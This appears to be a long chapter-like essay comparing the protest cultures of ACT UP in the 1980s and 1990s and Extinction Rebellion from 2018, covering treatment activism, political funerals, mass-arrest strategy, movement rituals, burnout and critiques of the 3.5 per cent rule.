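On 10 March 1987 the playwright Larry Kramer gave a speech in Manhattan. According to PBS, he asked everyone on one side of the audience to stand and told them, "you could be dead in less than five years". Two days later 300 people founded ACT UP.

ACT UP New York held open meetings every Monday evening. Attendees decided by majority vote, so one or two objectors could not hold up everyone else as they could in the Clamshell Alliance. Jim Eigo, who became one of the group's experts on drug trials, attended his first meeting in November 1987 because he sat down in the wrong room. He stayed because the people around him were plainly running the meeting themselves. The sociologist Deborah Gould, a former member of ACT UP in Chicago, quotes his account and dozens of others in *Moving Politics* (2009).

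Committees did much of the work between meetings. The Treatment and Data Committee studied drugs and trials, while others handled areas such as housing and publicity. Women, people of colour and people with immune disorders had their own caucuses. Affinity groups planned actions with little supervision from the full meeting.

Members who had taken part in anti-nuclear and feminist peace protests taught the others how to be arrested. Trainees practised going limp and learned what charges they might face. At a protest, supporters who were not risking arrest wrote down names, contacted lawyers and waited outside police stations until everyone was released. This help could be urgent because some of those arrested were ill and needed their medicine.

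ACT UP held its first action on Wall Street on 24 March 1987 to protest the price of AZT, the only drug then approved to treat AIDS. It returned a year later with 700 marchers, and police arrested 111 of them, according to POZ's *All in Good Time*. On 14 September 1989 a few members got onto the floor of the New York Stock Exchange and stopped trading, which ACT UP New York describes as a first in the exchange's history. Days later the manufacturer cut the price of AZT by a fifth.

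The largest early action took place on 11 October 1988 at the Rockville, Maryland, headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States. Groups from across the country sent about 1,000 people, and police arrested 180 of them, according to Fightback NYC's *Seize Control of the FDA*. The organisers blamed many agencies for the epidemic, but they chose the FDA because it had the most direct control over their main goal, "getting drugs into bodies", as WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) explains.

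ACT UP protesters mostly broke trespass and obstruction laws, which they did not oppose, but members who gave out clean needles broke a law they did oppose. New York made it a crime to possess a syringe without a prescription, so people who injected drugs shared needles and infected one another with HIV. Police arrested activists for handing out needles in Manhattan in March 1990, and in 1991 a judge acquitted eight of them. She accepted the necessity defence, which suited their case because a clean needle directly protects the person who uses it.

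### Authority from illness and from study

Rawls thought that lawbreakers accept punishment to prove they are sincere. People with AIDS hardly needed to prove this, since they would die if the government delayed. They could also describe a policy's effects from experience. An HIV test had been available since 1985, and many people who tested positive had years of outwardly normal health ahead of them in which to organise.

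Many Americans thought people with AIDS had brought the disease on themselves. Nursing Clio's *Love and Rage* (2017) recalls that Senator Jesse Helms traced every American case to sodomy, and that journalists called haemophiliacs and infected babies "innocent victims", as if other patients were guilty. Gandhi had told the volunteers at Vykom that suffering would open their opponents' eyes. But people who believed gay men deserved to suffer were unlikely to be moved by their suffering, so ACT UP needed another way to get their attention.

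The sociologist Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes how AIDS activists without scientific training got researchers to take them seriously. They began by learning the technical vocabulary. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing scripts for a film company, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. His list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other ACT UP members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high and understood none of it until she had read it about ten times.

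Harrington's first talk to government-funded researchers was so inaccurate that one of them, Douglas Richman, said he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later called Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Scientists were used to judging arguments on their merits, so they found it hard to ignore activists who had learned to argue in technical terms.

The activists also claimed to represent patients. Researchers needed volunteers who would join their trials and follow the rules. Activists could say what would make patients willing to do so, and they could also bring hundreds of angry people to a researcher's building. Epstein thinks much of their influence came from persuading officials that they could do both. But their claim to represent all patients was open to question. Michelle Roland, a former activist, later said that she had represented activists, who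 were only "a subset of people with AIDS". Most of the leading treatment activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and their education and connections helped them gain access.

Activists often combined moral and scientific arguments. Early trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men. ACT UP argued that women, drug users and people from minority groups deserved fair access to experimental treatment, and that testing a drug on such similar patients could not show how it would work in everyone else. Researchers who wanted uniform groups therefore had to answer both arguments.

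Activists also took sides in existing scientific disputes. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished between "fastidious" trials, which use uniform patients to get clean results, and "pragmatic" trials, which include the variety and messiness of ordinary medical practice. ACT UP supported pragmatic trials and could cite respected doctors and statisticians who agreed, so its opponents could not easily dismiss the position as a layman's misunderstanding.

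### How a demand for experimental drugs became policy

In 1988 most patients could get an unapproved drug only by joining a trial, and many did not qualify. Terry Sutton, an activist with an infection that threatened his sight, wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save it. He had already taken another drug for the same infection, so the researchers excluded him to avoid biasing their results. "The idea of clean data terrifies me," he told a gay newspaper in 1989, shortly before he died. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later.

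In April 1988, members of the Treatment and Data Committee presented government researchers with an alternative. Under their plan, which became known as parallel track, doctors could prescribe a drug that had passed its first safety tests while trials tested whether it worked. It would be available to people who were ineligible for those trials and had no other reasonable treatment. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) reconstructs what happened next, mainly from interviews with those involved.

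Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that ran the government's AIDS trials, at first took the usual scientific view that only controlled trials could show whether a drug worked, and that wider access must not compete with them. He also thought good trials would help more people in the end. Activists replied that giving drugs to people who could not join a trial would not take anyone away from it. They pointed out that desperate patients were already spoiling the data by lying to get into trials and secretly taking other medicines, and argued that patients would have less reason to cheat if they could get a drug another way.

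The activists combined this argument with pressure. In February 1989 a busload of protesters, who had called Fauci a murderer, went to his agency to demand the release of another experimental drug. After a two-hour meeting he promised to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Too Much Too Fast* (1989), and the drug was released within months. In June he endorsed parallel track in a speech in San Francisco, without warning the FDA or his superior. In July the head of the Public Health Service described a very similar policy to Congress.

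The first drug released in this way was ddI, an alternative for people who could not tolerate AZT. Officials and the manufacturer agreed on the arrangements that autumn, before the government had written general rules. More than 21,000 people received ddI between 1989 and 1991, according to the FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*.

ACT UP did not win this alone. Levi points out that the Reagan administration already wanted to regulate drug companies less, and that the companies wanted to sell drugs sooner. In the autumn of 1988 the FDA announced faster approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases, partly at the urging of a task force led by Vice President George Bush. Government agencies were also competing for the activists' approval. But parallel track was ACT UP's own proposal, and Fauci changed his mind after talking to its members and to Martin Delaney, who ran a treatment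 group in San Francisco. This is much stronger evidence of influence than exists for most protests, where one can show only that a policy changed after a march.

The drugs were disappointing. In Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20*, a treatment activist recalls voting on an FDA advisory committee in 1992 to approve ddC, a drug related to ddI, because people desperately needed new treatments, not because it looked effective. He concludes that the benefits of ddI were short-lived and that ddC had none. By 1992 several leading activists had moved back towards the fastidious trials they once criticised, because they wanted to know which drugs worked. Others accused them of being seduced by science. The expertise that gave them access to officials had also changed what they thought patients needed.

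### Turning grief into anger

AIDS had been killing people for years before gay men and lesbians took to the streets. In *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion*, an interview with Kinsman, Gould explains why they waited. In the early 1980s they nursed the sick, lobbied politicians and held candlelit vigils. Gould read gay and lesbian newspapers from the period and found expressions of pride in this work, but also shame about being gay and fear that confrontation would lead to more rejection, a risk that respectable activism avoided.

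In June 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Gould thinks this decision changed how people felt, because it came when deaths were rising and some conservatives were calling for quarantine or for tattooing people with HIV. A San Francisco group began holding sit-ins over AIDS that September, six months before ACT UP formed.

In Gould's account, ACT UP then taught its members how to feel about the crisis, tying grief to anger and both to confrontational protest. It told gay people to take pride in their sexual difference and said the shame belonged to the government. At a 1988 display of the AIDS Memorial Quilt, whose panels each commemorated someone who had died, ACT UP handed out a leaflet urging mourners to show their anger to the people who had "helped make the quilt possible", meaning the government. Gould believes that members who repeated such words,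 chants and actions came to feel the anger they were expressing and to feel that they had a right to it.

Gould's *Life During Wartime* (2002) draws on interviews, leaflets and the gay press. The leaflets and newspapers are good evidence that gay activists changed the way they talked about AIDS. It is harder to show that ACT UP changed what they felt, because angry people may have joined and calmer ones stayed away. Many of her interviewees were also recalling the most intense years of their lives. But some of them describe their feelings changing during a meeting. Charles King sobbed at the back of his first one because at last he could fight back, and he thought that even if they lost, "I wouldn't be going down alone".

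Gould compares the excitement of these meetings and protests to Durkheim's effervescence. Some of it came from things a church would not have offered. The meetings were a good place to find a lover, and members made jokes about death that outsiders would have found shocking. One affinity group turned the chant "How many more must die?" into a T-shirt that read "Harmony Moore Must Die". In April 1990, police in Chicago arrested nearly 150 people at a protest for national health care and put them all in one large room. An officer ordered them to stop kissing and to sit boy-girl-boy-girl. A member named Ortez Alderson kept standing up to remind everyone that same-sex kissing was not allowed in the jail, and each time they all started kissing again.

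When Alderson was dying, Gould and another member, Jeanne Kracher, carried him and changed his nappy five times in one night. Members often cared for one another as a family or congregation might otherwise have done. This gave them a reason to carry on even when a protest failed, because their friends still needed looking after.

The critic Douglas Crimp, himself a member of ACT UP, worried that some activists were using protest to avoid their grief and their fear of dying. His essay "Mourning and Militancy" (1989) begins from Freud's view that mourning is slow work, which others should not interrupt. Gay men had to mourn while newspapers and politicians insulted or ignored their dead, so Crimp understood why mourning became militancy for many of them. But he thought that blaming the government for every death let some activists treat every death as preventable and avoid facing what no protest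 could change. He also objected when activists scolded people who felt only numb or depressed. He wanted people to be able to mourn without giving up protest.

Gould and Crimp describe much the same process. She writes that ACT UP let people "shelve their grief for a period", which helped them act, and he asks what happens to grief that is set aside. Her later account of the group's decline supports his worry. Members were supposed to be angry and hopeful, and those who despaired had nowhere in the group to say so. *AIDS Activism and the Oral History Archive* (2003) reports that the activist Jean Carlomusto said in a 1993 video by Gregg Bordowitz that footage of activists had become a site of mourning because so many of the people in it were dead.

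### Political funerals

The artist David Wojnarowicz was impatient with memorial services. On the back of the jacket he wore to a protest in 1988, he asked people to forget about burying him if he died of AIDS and "just drop my body on the steps of the FDA". In his memoir *Close to the Knives* (1991), he worried that his friends were becoming "professional pallbearers" who polished their funeral speeches while waiting for the next death. He imagined them driving each body to Washington at a hundred miles an hour and leaving it on the steps of the White House.

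An ACT UP affinity group called the Marys decided to act on his words. The group had ten or eleven members, according to the photographer Stephen Barker, who told Dazed that they also drew on the political funerals of Ireland and South Africa. A political funeral is a public funeral or scattering of ashes held to protest against those held responsible for the death. The Marys advertised in a newsletter for people with AIDS, offering to carry out the wishes of anyone who wanted a political funeral.

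Wojnarowicz died on 22 July 1992, aged 37. A week later hundreds of people walked through the East Village behind a banner with his name, his dates and the words "died of AIDS due to government neglect". According to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation, they carried sunflowers, snare drums and copies of his work. Streahle describes someone reading from his memoir and the mourners screaming in the street. They finished with a silence and a pyre.

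On 11 October 1992 the AIDS Memorial Quilt covered part of the National Mall in Washington. David Robinson, who organised a march that day, called the Quilt useful and important but also "very beautiful", and he wanted people to see something that was not beautiful. Eleven people carried the ashes of lovers, relatives and friends from the Capitol to the White House, and the procession behind them grew to about 8,000, according to aCurator. The marchers pushed past police on horses and motorcycles and threw the ashes through the fence onto the lawn. Film collected by the ACT UP Oral History Project shows people emptying boxes, urns and plastic bags and then sitting down in front of the mounted police.

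Mark Fisher, a member of the Marys, asked his friends to let people see his body. In a statement he wrote before his death, he asked them to "bury me furiously" and said he wanted to show the reality of his death because many people still did not think of AIDS as a political crisis. On 2 November 1992, the day before the presidential election, his friends carried his open coffin through Manhattan to President Bush's campaign headquarters, with a banner accusing Bush of murdering him.

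In a speech for Fisher's funeral, Jon Greenberg, another of the Marys, recalled how frightened the group had been before a risky action. He said they had pushed through the fear together and "each became part of the other", which resembles Durkheim's account of how collective ritual binds a group. Greenberg died the following summer, and his friends held a political funeral for him too.

These funerals followed a form that mourners could repeat. They carried a banner with the person's name, the dates and whoever they blamed for the death, then marched in procession to drums and gave speeches at the door of someone in power. The authority a priest normally has over a funeral came instead from the dead person's instructions, which friends felt bound to follow even when the police objected. In July 1993 police in Washington stopped the Marys from carrying Tim Bailey's open coffin to the White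 House. His friends protested that they were executing his will, and fought to get the coffin out of the van.

ACT UP made some use of churches. Fisher's friends held a service at Judson Memorial Church before they set out, and Wojnarowicz had a separate memorial at St Mark's Church. But the political part of each funeral required no belief in an afterlife. Mourners could not console themselves that the dead man was in a better place, but the banner identified someone they could hold responsible for his death. That may be why political funerals suited a group whose members expected funerals of their own.

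### Stop the Church

On 10 December 1989, ACT UP and an abortion-rights group, Women's Health Action and Mobilization, protested at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York during Sunday Mass. They opposed Cardinal John O'Connor, the city's Catholic archbishop, because he campaigned against abortion and teaching people to use condoms. Most reports put the crowd outside at about 4,500, although the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Stop the Church* gives more than 7,000. Police made 111 arrests. Courts sentenced the protesters to community service, and those who refused it stood trial but did not go to jail.

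Several affinity groups had planned to go inside and lie down silently in the aisles, but other protesters began to shout, and some chained themselves to pews. Time's *In A Rage over AIDS* reported that when the cardinal asked the congregation to stand and pray, they chanted the Lord's Prayer at the top of their voices to drown out the noise. The protesters had interrupted a ritual that the parishioners could all perform without preparation.

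One protester, Tom Keane, took the wafer at Communion, which Catholics believe has become the body of Christ. Accounts differ on whether he threw it down, crumbled it or spat it out, but it ended up on the floor. Critics talked about this more than anything else that happened that day. Mayor Ed Koch, who was in the congregation, complained of "fascist tactics", according to the Catholic League's *Covering Up for ACT UP*. Andy Humm, a spokesman for a gay rights coalition, called the demonstration "stupid and wrong-headed", in a newspaper report quoted in GetReligion's *Those 1989 Act-Up protests*.

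ACT UP's members also disagreed about Keane's gesture. Gay in the 80s' *1989 ACT UP Disrupt Mass at St Patricks Cathedral New York* (2019) reports that some condemned it as disrespectful, while others found it understandable given the Church's behaviour as people died. Critics inside the group had a strategic point, because parishioners had not made the cardinal's policies and the wafer allowed the Church to talk about sacrilege instead of condoms. One participant defended the protest to RFE/RL by comparing it to Jesus throwing the money lenders out of the temple, a story he had learned in catechism class. He was using the Church's own authority against it, much as King had quoted Augustine to the clergymen of Birmingham.

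Defenders also say that the protest made ACT UP known around the world. It undoubtedly won publicity, and critics can point to the politicians and gay leaders who condemned it, but we can't tell from either how many people changed their minds about AIDS. Officials kept listening to ACT UP, and in the following years they gave treatment activists votes on the committees that oversaw government drug trials. The scientists running those trials needed the activists' help and had little reason to care what happened to a Communion wafer. If ACT UP lost supporters, they were most likely sympathetic Catholics, whose help it also needed to get schools to teach teenagers about condoms.

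Some participants also saw the protest as a success because of the experience they shared. Harrington's favourite memory was of leaving the cathedral, marching around the city and sitting down in Times Square, when "it seemed like we were free". An action can strengthen a group's solidarity while losing it outside support, and members who are enjoying the solidarity may be slow to notice the loss.

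### The decline of the early 1990s

At its height, ACT UP had more than eighty groups in the United States and a few dozen abroad. By the mid-1990s many had disbanded, and attendance in New York had fallen sharply. Most of this decline came before 1996, when new drug combinations made HIV a manageable condition for many patients.

Deaths took experienced members from ACT UP, and nursing the dying exhausted others. Gould thinks despair did more damage. In the early years, members believed they could save their own lives and their friends' lives, but they began to doubt this as they learned more about the virus and how many different people it was killing. They had also assumed ACT UP could take on every problem at once, but now work for one group of patients seemed to take time from another.

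This fear made old disagreements about race, sex and class much worse. In *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History*, Gould describes how the treatment activists' access to senior scientists in 1989 and 1990 divided the group. Some members, many of them white men with HIV, now wanted to concentrate on speeding up research. They had doctors and housing but no drug that worked. Others pointed out that a new drug would not help patients who could not afford a doctor. When they raised the needs of women, prisoners or people of colour, someone would ask, "What does this have to do with AIDS?"

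The question was often absurd. The official definition of AIDS left out infections that were killing women with HIV, and ACT UP campaigned for several years and made the government change it. Gould thinks the question reflected racism and sexism, but also terror. Tim Miller, a member in Chicago, thought the men who asked it were desperate because "the clocks were ticking", and many of them did die. Gould also rejects the later verdict that ACT UP was simply racist, because it ignores the members of colour and their allies who fought over these issues and won. Keith Cylar, a Black member in New York, said in 1990 that the group was as racist as any other. He preferred to tell people exactly what they had done wrong and how to correct it, and he thought they were improving.

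Some members accused white gay men of caring only about themselves, while others accused women and people of colour of building a political movement on gay men's graves. ACT UP had taught its members to turn fear into anger at an opponent, and those who felt betrayed by their friends turned the same anger on them. Gould suspects that the early solidarity had come so easily that nobody took the time to build trust.

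In 1992 Harrington and other treatment activists from the Treatment and Data Committee left to form the Treatment Action Group. They could now negotiate without answering to ACT UP's weekly meeting, which lost many of the people whose knowledge had made officials listen. Epstein describes a division between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists, which recreated within the movement the gap between scientists and patients that it had set out to close. The San Francisco chapter had split in 1990, with both halves keeping the ACT UP name. ACT UP/Golden Gate became one of the leading treatment groups, while ACT UP San Francisco later fell under the control of people who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

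Gay leaders outside the movement who expected greater acceptance from society, especially after Bill Clinton's election in 1992, saw less reason to put up with ACT UP's rudeness. The Chicago chapter closed in January 1995. Gould became depressed when it ended, and she thinks many others did too.

The Philadelphia chapter grew while others were shrinking, because it recruited in the city's poor Black and Latino neighbourhoods, where the epidemic was increasingly concentrated. In January 2004 two busloads of its members carried a black coffin to the front garden of a New Jersey judge who had sentenced Greg Smith, a prisoner with HIV, to 25 years for allegedly biting a guard, although saliva does not transmit the virus. Smith had died in custody. The New York chapter also survived, though it was smaller. Gay City News' *ACT UP Returns to St. Patrick's Cathedral 30 Years Later* (2019) reported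 that some of the original protesters returned to the cathedral in December 2019 to tell the Church again to stay out of public health.

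## Extinction Rebellion and its attempt to build a protest culture

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, asked its supporters to risk jail over a danger that most of them had not yet felt. Its founders could not rely on a common religion to unite these people, or on illness, which had brought together the dying and those nursing them in ACT UP. They therefore tried to design a protest culture, with written principles, public mourning and organised care for activists.

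### Demands, local groups and the plan to fill the cells

Several experienced campaigners, including Roger Hallam, Gail Bradbrook and Simon Bramwell, had worked together since 2016 in a group called Rising Up!, mostly attracting little attention. In December 2017 Hallam wrote a paper that challenged the usual advice against frightening the public. He accepted that most people might stop listening, but he expected 1 to 5 per cent to be scared enough to act. He argued that the group should ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. According to Carvalho and Gardner's *Extinction Rebellion*, an overview of research on the movement, Bradbrook and some others wanted more preparation first, but the group went ahead.

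On 31 October 2018 about 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament for a "Declaration of Rebellion" and blocked a road. Police arrested fifteen of them. The movement demanded that the government tell the truth about the climate, cut net carbon emissions to zero by 2025 while halting the loss of species, and set up a citizens' assembly to decide how. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected by lot like a jury, who hear evidence and reach a decision together.

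Anyone who accepted these demands and ten "principles and values" could start a local group, and by June 2021 Britain had 420 of them. The principles commit activists to nonviolence, to limiting the power of any one group member, and to avoiding "blaming and shaming" individuals. Working groups called circles made decisions within their own areas, and a proposal needed only to be "safe enough to try". This standard was easier to meet than the Clamshell Alliance's consensus, and it let groups act quickly. Activists also formed affinity groups of eight to twelve people, and the movement trained them in nonviolent direct action.

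Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, wanted so many arrests that police would run out of cells. In an interview quoted in *A New Climate Movement* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020), he said the state would have to choose between "repression on a mass scale" and inviting the protesters to talk. In April 2019 thousands of people occupied four sites in central London, including Waterloo Bridge and Oxford Circus, where they parked a pink boat. Police made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people. The environment secretary met activists on 30 April, and the House of Commons declared a climate emergency the next day. In June Parliament committed Britain to net zero by 2050, twenty-five years later than the movement wanted.

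Police made more than 1,800 arrests during a second, two-week protest in October 2019. They also imposed a London-wide ban on the protest, which the High Court later ruled unlawful. This time the government offered no comparable concessions. Hallam's theory implied that more arrests would win more concessions. The outcome in October is evidence against it, although he could reply that the numbers were still far too small.

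### Science, respectability and citizens' assemblies

Extinction Rebellion took much of its moral authority from climate science. Its public talks presented the evidence on warming and extinction before turning to civil disobedience. Climate Matters' *Telling the Truth, Uniting Behind the Science* describes a study of how it and similar groups used such evidence. The researchers thought the groups communicated science effectively but left the hierarchy of scientific knowledge largely intact. ACT UP's treatment activists had learned enough to argue with researchers about the design of drug trials, whereas climate activists mostly asked the public to believe the experts.

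Scientists could establish the danger of climate change, but not what activists should demand. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Activists could argue that a rich country should reach net zero much sooner, but that is a claim about fairness, on which climate scientists have no special authority.

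Rawls thought most economic policy was a poor target for civil disobedience because it depends on uncertain judgments. Extinction Rebellion's demand for a citizens' assembly helped with this difficulty, since ordinary citizens would make those judgments and activists did not have to defend a detailed policy of their own. Committees of the House of Commons convened a climate assembly of 108 people in 2020, but its recommendations did not bind the government.

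The movement also relied on the respectability of its defendants. A sixty-year-old former midwife, the child of a solicitor, told a court about growing up with great respect for the law and never having protested before. A great-grandmother born in 1942 said she belonged to "the generation whose complacency has led to this emergency". Others pointed out that a criminal record would harm a retired person less than a schoolchild. Such defendants were hard to dismiss as habitual troublemakers, and their willingness to plead guilty gave the proof of sincerity that Rawls asked for.

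*Extremism Rebellion* (2019), a report from the British think tank Policy Exchange, argued that the movement's leaders wanted to break down liberal democracy and that many followers did not know it. It also argued that anyone who accepts planned mass lawbreaking in a democracy condones the breakdown of the rule of law, an argument that would condemn ACT UP as well. Carvalho and Gardner counter the claim about the leaders' aims by pointing out that the movement asked the existing state to reform and accepted the courts' punishments. Its leaders sometimes talked of revolution, but the demands that people signed up to were much more modest.

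### Who took part

Saunders and colleagues interviewed 303 people at the two London protests of 2019, received 232 longer questionnaires and collected details of 213 people charged after the April protest. The average age was 41, and women outnumbered men. About 85 per cent had a degree or were studying for one, and about two-thirds called themselves middle-class. Half had been on five or fewer demonstrations before. People aged 56 and over made up 23 per cent of the crowd but 32 per cent of those charged. Only about one in seven people who took a leaflet completed the longer questionnaire, so its results are approximate.

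About 11 per cent of respondents belonged to a church or other religious organisation, while 76 per cent belonged to an environmental one. The researchers asked about membership, not belief, so they would have missed believers without a congregation. Even so, churches did not supply most of the protesters, unlike in Birmingham.

The survey also found that many participants hardly knew one another. About a fifth had come alone, compared with an average of 7 per cent at 69 other European demonstrations. During one court hearing, a man and a woman in their fifties watched police footage of her arrest, realised they had been sitting next to each other in the road, and hugged a little awkwardly. Volunteers from the movement's wellbeing teams waited outside police stations and attended hearings, but many defendants had never met them.

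The Clamshell Alliance had avoided this problem by requiring everyone to join an affinity group before risking arrest. Extinction Rebellion wanted much larger numbers, so it accepted people without one. But by October 2019, 69 per cent of those surveyed had already taken part in an action with a local group, and far more had heard about the protest from fellow members.

### Mock funerals, die-ins and the Red Rebels

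Maria Nita, who teaches religious studies at the Open University, attended more than fifty of the movement's protests between 2019 and 2022. In *Sacred Waters, Sacred Earth*, she describes processions with coffins, wreaths and black clothes, as well as die-ins, at which activists drop to the ground and lie in silence. Mourners at a funeral gather around a dead person they will remember, whereas at a die-in only the bystanders are left standing. Nita thinks this makes them consider that extinction would leave nobody alive to mourn.

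The Red Rebels, performers with whitened faces and long red robes, move slowly and silently through protests. The red represents the blood of species that have died out or will die out. Activists also hold grief circles, where they take turns describing how they feel about the climate crisis while the others listen without arguing or offering solutions.

ACT UP had carried bodies and ashes to the doors of people it held responsible. Extinction Rebellion's coffins were empty, and its principles discouraged blaming individuals. That probably made its mourning easier for strangers to join but left them less sure what to do with their anger. When Saunders and colleagues asked participants how climate change made them feel, frustration, worry and anger were the most common answers. ACT UP's mourners were grieving for friends, whereas many climate activists were grieving for species and for people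 they would never meet.

In 2019 activists entered the Roman Baths museum in Bath and floated in water that worshippers had once considered sacred, while others formed a protective ring around them. The floating bodies represented the victims of rising seas. The organiser, whom Nita interviewed, was neither pagan nor religious, but she had a degree in religious studies, "loved ritual" and used the form of a religious rite without the belief.

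### How secular the movement was

Nita traces these practices to the counterculture of the 1960s, anti-nuclear protest, and the British road protests of the 1990s, when activists lived in trees to stop builders from felling them. Many of those activists were eco-pagans, who consider the earth sacred and see protest as a way of defending it. Nita's *Religion as culture of resistance* credits pagans with an important role in developing the direct action training that British climate activists now receive. They cannot have invented it, since the anti-nuclear Clamshell Alliance was using similar training in 1977. But the pagan and anti-nuclear movements overlapped. The American pagan writer Starhawk, for example, belonged to a collective of nonviolence trainers and took part in anti-nuclear protests in the 1980s.

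Nita also finds a Christian pattern in the movement. An activist who lets police carry her away gains authority by being vulnerable, and onlookers may begin to feel like oppressors. This resembles Christian ideas of sacrifice, but the resemblance does not show that activists were drawing on Christianity. Gregg explained the same effect on onlookers in psychological terms in 1935.

The founders sometimes used religious language. Bradbrook said that she had prayed for the "codes for social change" after a spiritual awakening brought on by psychedelic plants, and that the answer came within a month. Marwege (2024), in *Spiritual References, Protest and New Environmental Movements*, argues that such language brought in more supporters, helped turn private grief into collective action, and expressed a view of nature's value that scientific language could not convey. She worries that ceremonies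 combining pagan, Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and indigenous traditions flatten the differences between them, and that the movement invited religious groups on its own terms to widen its support.

Marwege relies largely on leaders' statements and official documents, which may not tell us much about ordinary protesters. At an event called Letters to the Earth, Nita heard activists apologise to the planet, one of them for using it "as a credit card with no spending limits". She thought they were really confessing to one another, and she noticed that activists seldom spoke of the earth as sacred at public protests. Religious members did bring their own rites. In April 2019, Christians washed protesters' feet for Maundy Thursday and Jewish members held a Passover Seder (Religion in Public, *Extinction Rebellion and the new visibility of religious protest*, 2019).

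Extinction Rebellion's rules and demands were secular, and nobody had to believe in God or a sacred earth to join. Its rituals were less secular than its membership, but an unbeliever could take part in them as theatre while the person beside her prayed, and the movement did not ask either to explain why.

### Regenerative culture and burnout

The founders expected activists to become exhausted, so they promoted rest, mutual care and repair of conflict, which the movement called regenerative culture. Members divided it into care for oneself, for other people and for the planet. Groups checked how everyone felt at the start of a meeting, talked through an action afterwards, met people with food when police released them, and encouraged tired members to take a break. Some groups did much more of this than others.

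Carvalho and Gardner summarise a study by Giæver and Russell, who interviewed members in several countries. Interviewees described anxiety, depression and guilt. Some had burned out from the responsibility and from doing several jobs in the movement at once. They used regenerative practices to recover so they could act again, but they also said protesting made their feelings about the climate easier to bear.

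The interviews show that members valued this care but that it did not prevent burnout. They cannot show whether more people would have burned out without it. Researchers would need to compare groups that practised it with similar groups that did not, and trace the people who left, to find out. The practice also conflicted with the movement's message, because someone who believes that only a few years remain to prevent catastrophe will find it hard to take a month off.

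Sian Vaughan, a retired head teacher from Wales, wrote an afterword to the report by Saunders and colleagues. She had been to three demonstrations before she travelled to London in April 2019 with a tent and a one-way coach ticket. Police arrested her twice that month, and she then went home and helped set up a local group. After another arrest in October, she despaired that so much disruption had achieved so little. She still planned to return when the pandemic lockdown ended, partly because she was retired and could take the risk more safely than most. She praised the support of other activists, but she also wrote that doing nothing would make her complicit, a belief that resembles the religious duty to bear witness.

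### The train at Canning Town

On the morning of 17 October 2019, two activists climbed onto the roof of an underground train at Canning Town, in a working-class part of east London. Commuters on the platform shouted and threw things at them, then dragged them down, and some kicked one of them. Activists also stopped trains elsewhere that morning.

Many members had argued against the plan. In an earlier poll on one of the movement's online channels, about seven in ten respondents opposed action on the underground no matter how it was done. Opponents thought it absurd for a climate group to stop electric public transport, and they feared for everyone's safety on a crowded platform. Those who went ahead believed economic disruption made governments respond. Activists had also stopped a train at Canary Wharf in April, and nobody had attacked them.

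The objectors could not stop the action. Any affinity group that accepted the movement's principles could act in its name, and this action was nonviolent. Carvalho and Gardner cite Canning Town as an example of how decentralisation makes controversial actions hard to prevent. Members of the Clamshell Alliance had been furious in 1978 when a few leaders made a decision without consulting them. Extinction Rebellion had the opposite problem, because its members made their views known but nobody had the authority to enforce them.

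The pictures dominated that day's news. Politicians condemned the action, and so did many activists. The movement's organisers acknowledged the anger and promised to look for ways to bring people together. Protesters went back to blocking roads. But the footage seemed to confirm what critics were already saying about class, because the people on the platform were trying to get to work and some would lose pay if they were late.

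The critics had some evidence. The police released records for 1,143 people arrested in April, of whom 90 per cent described themselves as white and five people described themselves as Black. The white share was close to that of England and Wales in the 2011 census, but the Black share was about an eighth of the national figure. The strategy of mass arrest discouraged people who had reason to fear the police or who would lose a job over a conviction. In interviews, people from ethnic minorities and working-class people said they were very concerned about the climate and wanted urgent government action, but had no interest in joining Extinction Rebellion. Carvalho and Gardner also report complaints that the movement treated poverty as a green lifestyle and ignored campaigns that working-class communities had been running for years. Many groups tried to improve, with mixed results, and the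 American branch added a fourth demand for racial and indigenous justice.

### The claim that 3.5 per cent is enough

Hallam's plan depended on a finding from Chenoweth and Stephan's data, in which every campaign that involved at least 3.5 per cent of a country's population had succeeded. Extinction Rebellion wrote the figure into its principles. Critical Muslim's *In Love and Rage* describes how Hallam combined it with mass arrest, so that enough people had to join, some had to go to jail, and everyone had to stay peaceful. In Britain 3.5 per cent meant about 2.3 million people, but the protests of 2019 drew tens of thousands.

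In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Kyle Matthews (2020), a researcher who belonged to the movement in New Zealand, objected that the figure, drawn mostly from campaigns against autocratic governments or occupying armies, did not apply to Extinction Rebellion. A dictator may fall when his soldiers stop obeying him. An elected government that declines to cut emissions quickly has little reason to fear a mutiny, and it can claim that voters chose its policy. Even if protesters brought it down, its successor would still have to replace the country's boilers and cars.

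The figure is also weak evidence that large crowds cause governments to fall. Many people join a revolution only once it looks likely to win, so a huge crowd may be a sign that the government is already collapsing. The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* (2023) notes that Chenoweth meant the figure as a description of past campaigns, not as advice. It also gives the counterexample of Hong Kong, where about two million people marched, more than a quarter of the population, and their movement still lost. An opinion piece published by PBS (2023) adds that social media has made it much easier to gather a crowd than it was fifty or a hundred years ago. A crowd of the same size may therefore represent less commitment today.

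Matthews thought the mistake led activists to concentrate on blocking capital cities and to neglect strategies that might have worked better. He found only one prominent challenge to the figure from inside the movement, by its spokesperson Rupert Read. To show how a poor tactic can spread, he cites the sociologist Sarah Soule's research on American students in the 1980s, who built shantytowns on campus to make their universities sell investments linked to South Africa. Other students judged the shantytowns by the publicity they attracted and copied them, but universities with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than those without. Universities that resisted selling may have provoked more shantytowns, so the tactic may not have caused the delay.

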